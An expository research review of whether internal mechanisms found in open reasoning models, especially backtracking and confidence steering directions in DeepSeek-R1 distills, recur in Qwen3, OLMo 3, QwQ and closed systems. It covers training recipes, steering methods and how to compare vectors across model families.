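# Whether mechanisms found in open reasoning models recur across model families and in closed systems

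## How open and closed reasoning models are made, and what counts as a replication

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The full text, from the first thought to the final answer, is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples of reasoning models, and Anthropic's Claude models can also reason at length before they answer. Studying what happens inside a model usually requires its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so most of this work uses open models, whose weights are published. In these models, researchers have reported internal directions that make the model go back and recheck its work, a few sentences that seem to determine how a trace ends, and signs that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. Most of these findings came first from the R1 distills,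 a set of Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. Whether they hold in other families, or in the o-series and Claude, depends on how the models were made and on what counts as the same finding.

### The training stages

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its OLMo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), and Alibaba's Qwen team used about 36 trillion (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Base models are now trained on some reasoning text too. Ettinger and colleagues put thinking traces into a late part of OLMo's base training, and the Qwen team raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in its second pretraining stage. Comparing a base model with its reasoning model therefore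 doesn't cleanly separate "before reasoning" from "after".

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a written solution, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the solution's $t$-th token, given the problem and the tokens before it. If the example solutions tend to put "Wait" before a correction, the model will learn to do the same. When a stronger model writes the examples, the procedure is called distillation and the result a distilled model. DeepSeek made the R1 distills this way and did not apply reinforcement learning to the distills themselves.

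Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs no example solutions. The model writes attempts, a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek and the Qwen team used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt gets the score $(r_i - \bar{r})/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so the score does not identify which step went wrong.

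In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text itself, as in RL, but training then moves its token probabilities towards those a teacher model gives along the same text. These training methods may well teach different things, so how each model was trained matters here.

### Inside the model

These open models are all transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads that list and adds to it. After the last layer, the list determines the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head weights the earlier tokens differently. A feed-forward block (an MLP) then processes each token separately.

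Because the residual stream is a vector, researchers can look for a direction in it that is associated with a behaviour. They commonly do this by subtracting the model's average activations without the behaviour from its average activations with it. If they add the direction to the stream while the model generates text, it is called a steering vector. A steering vector that changes the rate of backtracking, meaning that the model drops or rechecks its current line of reasoning, is a backtracking direction.

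### The models compared

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero without SFT, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational "cold-start" examples, then ran RL. They then selected good outputs, mixed them with non-reasoning data (about 800,000 samples in all, by the survey's count), and used the mixture for another round of SFT. They finished with a second RL stage that also targeted helpfulness and harmlessness.

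*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) followed the R1-Zero approach at a smaller scale. It applied PPO, an older RL algorithm, directly to base models with simple rule-based rewards, and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Accuracy and response length both grew, much as DeepSeek had seen with R1-Zero. Among small open models, this is close to a pure case of reasoning learned from reward without imitation.

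QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model of March 2025, is less well documented. The card text in DeepInfra's *QwQ 32B* lists SFT and RL as training stages, while the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes credits RL applied to a strong pretrained model. NVIDIA lists QwQ's starting point as Qwen2.5, the previous Qwen generation, and its training data as unknown. It is not public how much of QwQ's reasoning came from imitation, or what it imitated.

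Qwen3 needs two rows in a table of training methods because its flagships and its smaller models were trained differently. The flagships went through four stages: SFT on traces generated by QwQ-32B, RL on problems with checkable answers, a second SFT stage that merged a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode into one set of weights, and general RL with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. The first RL stage was small by the standards of pretraining. It used 3,995 problems, and over 170 training steps the 235B model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The smaller models were trained by SFT on the outputs of larger models, then by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or the 235B model. The Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of RL. A result on Qwen3-8B is therefore a result on a distilled model,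 as with the R1 distills, although the distillation method differs.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, with a combination of RL and methods informed by o3 and its other internal models, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). OpenAI has published no training details for the o-series beyond the use of RL, and Anthropic has said little about how it trains Claude to reason. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* leaves the architecture and size of o1 and o3-mini blank in its comparison tables.

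A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In the table, "active" is the number of parameters it uses for any one token.

| Model | Reasoning training | Size | Public checkpoints | Raw trace visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distills | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces; no RL | Up to 70B | Final weights; Qwen and Llama starting models | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL directly on the base model | 671B (37B active) | Final weights, base model | Yes |
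| DeepSeek-R1 | Cold-start examples, RL, SFT, second RL | 671B (37B active) | Final weights, base model | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL directly on a base model | 7B, 32B | Final weights, data, code | Yes |
| QwQ-32B | SFT and RL; no detailed recipe | 32.5B | Final weights | Yes |
| Qwen3 flagships | SFT on QwQ-32B's traces, RL, mode-merging SFT, general RL | 32B; 235B (22B active) | Final weights; no base model for the 32B | Yes |
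| Smaller Qwen3 models | SFT on larger models' outputs, then on-policy distillation | 0.6B to 14B; 30B (3B active) | Final weights, base models | Yes |
| OLMo 3 Think | SFT, preference tuning, RL with verifiable rewards | 7B, 32B | Every stage from base to final | Yes |
| gpt-oss | RL plus methods from OpenAI's internal models | 20.9B (3.6B active); 116.8B (5.1B active) | Final weights | Yes |
| OpenAI o-series | RL; recipe unpublished | Unpublished | None | No, summaries at most |
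| Claude | Mostly unpublished | Unpublished | None | Depends on the model |

The models in the table are less independent than they look. QwQ-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero and the Qwen members of the R1 distills all descend from the Qwen2.5 generation, and the first long reasoning traces used to train the Qwen3 flagships came from QwQ. Finding the same mechanism in an R1-distilled Qwen, QwQ and Qwen3 therefore doesn't amount to three independent replications. OLMo 3 and gpt-oss are better tests because their developers pretrained them separately.

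The released checkpoints determine which experiments are possible. OLMo 3 is the only family in the table that lets researchers compare the base model with the model after SFT, after preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and after RL. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used the OLMo checkpoints to measure how much more a model trusts a source with a sound method than one with misapplied technical jargon. The gap was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after preference tuning, 0.53 after RL and 0.61 in OLMo 3.1, which had a longer RL run. They call the rise monotonic, though preference tuning lowered the figure. All four models share a base, a tokenizer and a prompt format, so the difference very probably comes from the later training. Qwen3-32B has no such series, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that even its base model hasn't been released.

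Qwen3 makes up for this by letting users turn thinking on or off. Reasoning and non-reasoning models usually differ in training data, later training, tokenizer and scale all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning, as Althoubi (2026) explains in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. He ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes and found that, in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often with thinking on. He reports that an earlier attempt to run this control on a hosted model failed because the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort instead of an on/off switch. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model's AIME 2024 score without tools rises from 56.3% at low effort to 95.8% at high. The OLMo 3.1 Think and Instruct models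 are separate sets of weights from the same base, as Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, which uses them as a matched pair.

### Four claims in one word

A researcher who reports that a mechanism "recurs" in another model may mean only that the same behaviour appears there, for example that both models stop, write "Wait" and recheck a step. Reading traces is enough to establish this, and it may be all an outsider can establish about a closed system that shows its traces. But shared behaviour is weak evidence of shared internal computation. The Qwen team trained its flagships on QwQ's text, and a model that imitates text picks up its phrasing whether or not it learns the computation that produced it.

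A much stronger claim is that the same extraction method, rerun on the new model, yields a direction that causally affects the behaviour. To test this, the researcher collects new activations from that model, computes a new vector, adds it to the residual stream and counts how often the behaviour follows, ideally comparing the result against a random vector of the same length. This intervention is necessary because a direction that only predicts the behaviour may reflect information in the activations that nothing downstream uses.

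Even if the new vector works, it may work at a different depth or only with a much larger steering coefficient. Layer numbers don't carry over between models, since gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, Qwen3-8B has 36 and QwQ-32B has 64. Layer 12 is halfway up gpt-oss-20b but less than a fifth of the way up QwQ. A fraction of total depth is a fairer unit for comparison. Steering coefficients don't carry over either, because the typical length of the residual stream differs between models, so the same coefficient can make a small change to it in one model and a large change in another. One can scale the coefficient by that typical length, or compare how far each model's behaviour moved.

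A successful steering experiment doesn't show that the same internal computation produces the behaviour in both models, which is what many readers will take "recurs" to mean. Steering might increase backtracking in one model because the vector represents doubt about the last step, and in another because the vector makes the token "Wait" more likely regardless of doubt. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out, separately for each model, which attention heads and MLPs write the direction, on what inputs, and which later parts read it. That takes a lot of compute. Pradhan and Goley's causal tracing, a much coarser analysis, took two to three days per model and subject area on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

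### Why the angle between two vectors is no test

It would be convenient to take the backtracking vector from Qwen3, the one from OLMo 3, and measure the angle between them. The trouble is that each model has its own activation space, with its own arbitrary axes. Let $h$ be the residual stream and $R$ any rotation. Replace every $h$ by $Rh$, and change the weights so that each part of the network undoes the rotation when it reads the stream and applies it when it writes. The model's outputs stay the same, but a steering vector $v$ has become $Rv$, which can point anywhere. Two models that started from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same rotation. (The symmetry isn't exact in practice, because normalisation layers and the training algorithm give some axes a special role within one model. That still doesn't align Qwen's axes with OLMo's.)

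The angle between the two vectors is undefined if the residual streams have different numbers of entries. Even if the numbers match, two unrelated directions will be almost perpendicular. With 5,000 entries, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.014 in magnitude. The cosine would therefore be near zero whether or not the two vectors did the same job.

Angles between vectors are informative when two models share a starting point, such as a base model and the reasoning model made from it, or successive OLMo checkpoints, because later training usually changes the weights too little to scramble the axes. Across families, researchers have to compare what the vectors do. Pradhan and Goley trained separate probes, which are directions that sort activations into two classes, for Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They compared the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a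 random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. They trained each probe on one subject area and tested it on another. Probes for whether a source's method was sound scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while probes for whether its numbers were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. The two models show the same pattern, and the comparison didn't require aligning their activation spaces.

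### A weaker effect that may come from the prompt

The same study includes a replication that succeeds on some of these readings and is unclear on others. Pradhan and Goley gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure and asked for a single estimate. One source backed its claim with statistics that were sometimes impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 accounts. All six models tested, including Claude, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-5.4, gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones when that source stood alone.

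To see where in the network this happens, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the tokens that describe the source's method and statistics, which spoils the model's estimate, and then put the clean activations back at one layer and one region of the text at a time. The recovery score is

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{E}_{\text{restored}} - \hat{E}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat{E}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{E}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

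where $\hat{E}$ is the expected first digit of the answer. A score of 0 means that the restored piece made no difference, and 1 means that it brought back the original estimate. In Qwen3 32B the descriptive tokens mattered in the lower layers and the final token position in the upper ones. The descriptive tokens also mattered far more when the source stood alone than when other sources backed it, by a ratio of 7.7. In OLMo 3.1 32B Think the same pattern appeared with a ratio of 3.4, a little under half. The depth differed as well. In Qwen the handover from descriptive tokens to final position came around layer 48 of 64, whereas in OLMo the signal from the method text had faded by layer 25.

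Pradhan and Goley suspect that the prompt caused this difference, though it could be a real one between the models. They wanted to trace the estimate before any reasoning took place, so they forced each model to begin its reply with the answer. The Qwen team had trained Qwen3's non-thinking mode on examples with an empty thinking block. OLMo 3.1 Think has no such mode, so Pradhan and Goley had to insert an empty thinking block, a format absent from its training. A model may well respond more weakly and at unusual depths when the format is unfamiliar.

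Another of their results fits that suspicion. When the models ran normally, with reasoning on, a sound method shifted OLMo's estimate towards the lone source by 0.67 on a scale where 1 is complete adoption, compared with 0.24 for Qwen. OLMo was therefore more easily swayed in ordinary use, yet showed smaller effects under tracing. This evidence is inconclusive because the two measurements come from different conditions, and the OLMo tracing covered one subject area while the Qwen tracing covered three. A direct test would be to force Qwen3 into an equally unfamiliar format and see whether its ratio also drops. So far, the behaviour and the direction of the causal effect recur across the two models, but the effect's depth and strength differ for reasons nobody has established. The finer analysis of which heads and MLPs contribute exists only for Qwen.

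*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or". Its evidence that more thinking strengthens the effect comes only from Qwen3 and gpt-oss, whose users can turn reasoning off or adjust its amount. For the other open models, the researchers forced an empty thinking block, which those models had never seen in training. They could test closed models only through the developers' interfaces, where changing the question format alone reversed the direction of the result for Claude.

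## Backtracking directions in the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Constantin Venhoff and colleagues ran early steering experiments on backtracking in 2025. They tested whether behaviors in a reasoning trace, such as voicing doubt or abandoning an approach, each correspond to a direction in the residual stream. They studied three R1 distills, one built on Llama-8B and two on Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Most later work on backtracking uses their sentence labels or their method of computing steering vectors.

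### From labelled sentences to a steering vector

The experiment began with 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic puzzles and scientific reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o split the resulting traces into passages and gave each one of six labels: restating the problem, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking, which the instructions defined as deciding to change approach. In a trace for a riddle about a thing that has cities but no houses, GPT-4o labelled a sentence that began "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking, and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty. These two labels are hard to tell apart, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong one.

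They then computed one vector per behaviour by the difference-of-means method. Let $a_i$ be the residual stream at some layer for text position $i$, let $D$ be the set of all labelled positions, and let $D_+$ be those that belong to the behaviour. The vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} a_i$$

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three entries. If the mean activation before backtracking is (2, 1, 0.5) and the overall mean is (1, 1, 1), then the backtracking vector is the difference, (1, 0, −0.5). Before the model backtracks, the first entry is higher than usual on average, the third is lower, and the second is the same. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changes an activation of (1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0).

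Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the text has in common, but not other differences between the two groups. If backtracking sentences tend to come later in a trace or in harder problems, the vector will reflect that too. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3 and QwQ, raw vectors of this kind overlap substantially with the average activation of all reasoning text.

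Each layer has its own vector, and steering with each one in turn is slow. Venhoff and colleagues narrowed the choice with attribution patching, which estimates an intervention's effect without running it. The method computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to a layer's activations, which measures how sensitive the output is to each entry, and takes its dot product with the vector. If the gradient in the three-entry model were (0.3, 0.1, −0.2), the estimated effect of adding (1, 0, −0.5) would be 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4. One backward pass gives an estimate for every layer.

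The earliest layers of the Llama distill scored high, but the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular words (the vectors that represent input tokens before the first layer), so the researchers avoided those layers. The Qwen-14B distill didn't show this pattern. The researchers therefore had to find the right depth separately for each model, even though the models had learned from the same traces.

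The final test used 50 tasks held out from building the vectors. In all three distills, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had the corresponding effects on those behaviors. Meta and Alibaba pretrained Llama and Qwen separately, so shared base weights can't explain the agreement, but shared training text might, because all three distills learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues left open whether the findings extend to models trained by RL, such as QwQ, and other researchers have since looked for similar directions in QwQ, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

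### A direction already present in base Llama

Steering a behaviour with a direction doesn't show whether fine-tuning created that direction or the base model already had it. In July 2025, Ward, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using one of the same models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Venhoff was a co-author, and the labelling followed his earlier procedure.

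Ward and colleagues changed the recipe in two ways. First, they took activations from before the backtracking sentence, since a vector built from activations at the word "Wait" may partly encode the word itself. They tried different token offsets, and the vector worked best when it came from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. It worked better than a vector taken at the backtracking itself. They also tried all 32 layers, and layer 10, about a third of the way up, was near the best.

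The second change was to also run the traces generated by the distill, including the points where it backtracked, through base Llama and compute a separate vector from the base model's activations.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the near-zero value for two unrelated directions. The comparison is meaningful because the distill started from base Llama's weights. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the base-derived vector in the three-entry example were (0.8, 0.6, −0.4), its dot product with (1, 0, −0.5) would be 0.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.0. The lengths would be about 1.08 and 1.12, so the cosine would be about 0.83.

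In a post about the work, Ward and colleagues call the vectors "nearly identical", which I think is an overstatement. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees, so only about 55% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Some of the overlap may come from both models reading exactly the same tokens.

Ward and colleagues then steered both models with each vector. The vector derived from base Llama made the distill backtrack about as well as the distill's own vector did. Neither vector made base Llama backtrack. The researchers conclude that base Llama already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that reasoning training taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

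The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered in other words would have scored zero. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, before any reasoning training, reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, often using different words from those a reasoning model would use. The rate rose to 18.6% when the model was given the opening of a distill's trace, cut off just before the distill wrote "wait". The distill itself nearly always reflected.

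Zhu and colleagues also steered models that had no reasoning training, and their result seems to be the opposite of Ward's. Strengthening a reflection vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of its answers. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 57.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the base model Ward used.

The two results may well be compatible. Zhu and colleagues took their activations from the token immediately before "wait" and amplified whatever component of the vector was already present in the activation, whereas Ward and colleagues added a fixed amount. Zhu and colleagues mainly report accuracy and length, which don't settle whether the steered models backtracked more or just worked through the problem at greater length. A chat model has also had more training than a base model. Steering base Llama with both vectors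 and having people read the output for changes of mind, whatever words the model uses, would settle the question. A model may also have the direction without being able to reason with it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that steering base models closed much less of the accuracy gap to their reasoning versions for R1 distills than for models trained by RL. Among the distills, only larger base models made meaningful gains.

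### Noise also produces "Wait"

Pushing a network's activations far from their usual values can have many effects, so Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking vector with five other interventions on the distill. They added the mean activation, added random Gaussian noise, scaled up each activation, and added difference-of-means vectors for two other behaviours, deduction and restating the problem. The backtracking vector raised the "Wait" count far more than any of these.

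Random noise also made the distill write "Wait" more often, and the text stayed coherent in the outputs the researchers read. The paper calls this effect nontrivial and leaves it to future work, while the post calls it small next to that of the backtracking vector. The distill may have learned to recheck its work when something seems off, and random noise may trigger this. If so, part of the backtracking vector's effect could come from disruption in general and only the rest from its direction. The study doesn't separate the two, although the weaker results for the deduction and restating vectors suggest that disruption can't be the main cause.

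The "Wait" count is also a rough measure of backtracking. Ward and colleagues checked it against GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences the keyword picked out as backtracking, and the keyword caught 65% of all the sentences GPT-4o gave that label. At the strongest steering in the comparison, GPT-4o labelled only 48% of the sentences the keyword picked out as backtracking.

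When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they judged about 83% of those selected by keyword to be real backtracking, and they found that GPT-4o had sometimes labeled backtracking as uncertainty. I'd still read the steering curves as an upper bound on how much additional rethinking took place.

### What the direction represents

Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the vector simply makes the token "Wait" more likely. The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the network by the matrix the model uses at the end to turn its residual stream into token scores, so a vector that pushed directly towards "Wait" or "But" would give those tokens high scores. The base-derived vector at layer 10 did not. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering.

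This test rules out only a direct push toward "Wait". Any of the 22 layers after layer 10 could still convert the signal into a preference for that word. The test does show that the vector needs those later layers to work, which fits with it having no effect in base Llama, whose later layers are different.

If the model used this direction to trigger backtracking, you would expect activations to project strongly onto it just before the model backtracks and weakly otherwise. Ward and colleagues tested this by using the direction as a probe. They subtracted the mean from each token's activation and projected the remainder onto the vector. In the three-entry example, subtracting the mean from an activation of (1.6, 0.3, 1) leaves (0.6, −0.7, 0), and projecting that onto (1, 0, −0.5) gives a positive probe value of about 0.54.

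In the distill's traces, the probe was positive in most contexts, including some where no backtracking followed. Backtracking also sometimes happened when the probe was not positive. The direction can therefore cause backtracking but doesn't reliably predict it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines. They note that steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, as you would expect if this signal alone normally isn't enough. They present the result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model and say that other families and sizes need testing.

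Ward and colleagues looked for evidence that their backtracking vector represents uncertainty, the obvious candidate, but the results were inconclusive. Venhoff and colleagues had found that their own uncertainty and backtracking vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, though the vectors for most pairs of behaviours had little similarity.

*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) computed a reflection vector for R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the first token of each paragraph, sorting paragraphs into reflective and non-reflective by phrases such as "Let me check". On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the model's next-token predictions were more spread out in paragraphs just before a reflection (average entropy 0.73) than elsewhere (0.60). The difference is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, but it is based on some 50,000 pairs of paragraphs. However, the comparison pools all the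 problems, and hard problems probably cause both more spread and more reflection.

Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier on how strongly each layer's activation pointed along the reflection vectors, and it predicted whether the final answer was correct better than the last layer's activation did. In the Qwen-14B distill, the AUC was 0.85 against 0.72. They interpret this as showing that uncertainty triggers reflection. But they took the activations at the token that ends the reasoning, after all the reflection, so the result is little evidence of what triggered any particular "Wait".

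Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, with the 32B Qwen distill as one of their models. Each time it proposed an answer partway through a trace, they had it complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence cases.

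Adding this confidence vector right after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a next word such as "Wait" or "But" by 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.40. A vector built directly from the contrast between final and earlier proposals did slightly better on this measure but barely changed the model's stated confidence, which the confidence vector could lower by more than five points.

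So in this distill a representation of confidence affects whether the model rechecks an answer, but it may not be the same thing Ward and colleagues found. The confidence vector worked best about 70% of the way up the network, much later than their layer 10 of 32. It also concerned only the moment after an answer, and most of a trace comes before one.

### What steering does to accuracy

Neither of the first two studies was about whether the additional backtracking helps. Yan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both measured accuracy, and the table below shows their MATH-500 results for distills. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens. The two groups computed and applied their vectors differently, so the amounts are comparable only within a row.

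| R1 distill | Study | Reflection suppressed | No steering | Reflection promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Zhu and colleagues | 83.2%, 3,716 | 84.1%, 4,755 | 87.4%, 9,458 |
| Qwen-7B | Zhu and colleagues | 91.2%, 2,439 | 92.7%, 3,585 | 93.5%, 8,959 |
| Llama-8B | Yan and colleagues | 82.1%, 2,738 | 86.0%, 4,001 | 86.9%, 6,018 |
| Qwen-14B | Yan and colleagues | 89.2%, 2,247 | 91.4%, 3,315 | 91.9%, 5,789 |

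In every row, suppressing reflection cuts tokens by between a fifth and a third and lowers accuracy somewhat, while promoting it uses many more tokens for a small gain in accuracy. The smallest model gained the most from reflecting more, with accuracy rising 3.3 points as its output doubled in length. On the easier grade-school problems, Yan and colleagues cut the Qwen-14B distill's tokens by 43% with almost no change in accuracy.

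Much of the rechecking in the distilled models seems to confirm answers that were already right, at least on problems the models can mostly solve. This makes it harder to treat "Wait" as the point where they do their useful thinking.

### Features that precede "Wait"

The studies described so far first decided what backtracking looks like and then searched for a matching vector. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (October 2025) reversed that order in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They used the same pair of models as Ward and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and trained a crosscoder on the residual stream after layer 15. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models at once as sums of a few directions from a shared dictionary, which here had 32,768 entries, called features. Each feature has one direction for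 the base model and another for the distill, so their relative sizes roughly indicate whether the feature belongs to one model or both.

The researchers then estimated how much the probability of "Wait" would drop if each feature were set to zero. Measuring this directly would take more than 32,000 runs per example, so they used the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching, averaged over 620 traces cut off right before the first "Wait". They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

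The second group, whose features suppress "Wait", had more features specific to the distill than the first. This suggests that reasoning training taught the model to suppress "Wait" as well as to produce it, though Troitskii and colleagues warn that the sorting into base, shared and distill features is unreliable. Features in the second group were active where the model was starting over or finishing. One fired on the full stop at the end of the reasoning, and another on the final answer.

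To test what the features cause, they steered with each of the 100 at ten strengths, all on one prompt that asked for three primes adding up to 100. Adding the "Wait"-raising features often produced only repeated "wait", and subtracting them removed the word. Features from the other group changed the course of the reasoning. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its initial approach, repeatedly stated that it didn't know, or drifted into unrelated facts. Several features moved the model towards a final answer when steered in one direction and towards further reasoning when steered in the other.

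Because a single prompt is weak evidence, they also tested four features on 100 maths problems, on which the unsteered model scored 81%. They steered only the first 100 tokens because longer steering degraded the text. Three features from the "Wait"-lowering group gave accuracies of 79%, 81% and 84%, which can't be distinguished from no change with only 100 problems. The fourth, from the "Wait"-raising group, cut accuracy to 61%. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45% at the median.

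Troitskii and colleagues say that their method covers one model family and that they haven't traced how features in different layers feed into each other. Their results also suggest that the keyword counts Ward and colleagues relied on can understate backtracking, because a feature that makes "Wait" less likely can still send the model back to the beginning of the problem.

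## Backtracking directions in Qwen3, OLMo 3, QwQ and full-size DeepSeek-R1

Nearly all the reasoning models steered in the last section were R1 distills, which learned to backtrack by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Cheng and colleagues applied the same procedure to three models with 32 billion parameters: the Qwen distill, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3 32B Think. Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3 were both trained with RL, and the Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 3 independently of Qwen, so the comparison had a fair chance of showing whether the backtracking direction exists only in models trained to imitate R1.

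### One procedure on three models

Cheng and colleagues looked only at answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 12". A guess ("maybe it's 12") or a plan to check 12 doesn't count. This leaves out backtracking that happens before the model has an answer, but it makes models easier to compare, because at each of these positions the model can either stop or carry on.

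The researchers drew up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two multiple-choice sets covering science and general knowledge, and had each model write four traces per question. A language model then marked where each trace proposed an answer, with a precision of about 0.89 against the researchers' labels. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was one of seven backtracking words, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", 61% of the time in OLMo, 52% in Qwen3 and 62% in the distill. After the last proposal in a trace, the figure was below 2% in all three models.

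In all three models, the confidence direction was the difference of means between 100 proposals that the model rated with high confidence and 100 that it rated with low confidence. The commitment direction was the difference of means between proposals that ended the reasoning and proposals that didn't. It was built more like the earlier backtracking vectors, since its two groups differ mainly in whether the model kept reasoning. The confidence direction used no information about what the model did next.

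They computed both directions at two points in every layer. Because raw steering coefficients don't carry over between models, they expressed the steering strength α as a multiple of the residual stream's average length at that point, so α = 1 is a push of the same relative size in every model. They chose the layer on one set of proposals and tested it on 500 others, about half of them final.

The outcome is the steering gap, the difference in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word between subtracting the vector and adding it. In OLMo, subtracting the confidence direction raised this probability by 0.361 and adding it lowered it by 0.224, a gap of 0.585. The table also gives the gap in the model's stated confidence.

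| | OLMo 3 32B Think | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking gap, confidence direction | 0.585 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| Backtracking gap, commitment direction | 0.556 | 0.641 | 0.814 |
| Best layer of 64, confidence direction | 23 | 47 | 46 |
| Best layer of 64, commitment direction | 43 | 51 | 46 |
| Stated-confidence gap (0 to 9), confidence direction | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
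| Stated-confidence gap (0 to 9), commitment direction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The same extraction method, rerun on each model's own activations, gave a direction that changes how often the model backtracks in all three. This causal replication is much stronger evidence than finding "Wait" in the traces. However, the confidence direction worked best 36% of the way through OLMo's layers and more than 70% of the way through the layers of both Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues didn't trace which heads and MLPs write or read the direction, so the result doesn't establish that the three models decide whether to backtrack in the same way.

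Pradhan and Goley saw a similar difference in depth when they traced how models weigh sources. The relevant signal faded by layer 25 in OLMo but persisted until about layer 48 in Qwen, and they suspected that an unfamiliar prompt format was the cause. Cheng and colleagues steered OLMo inside its own ordinary reasoning traces and still found an early site. This makes it somewhat more likely that OLMo does this kind of processing in earlier layers, though two experiments on different behaviours can't settle it.

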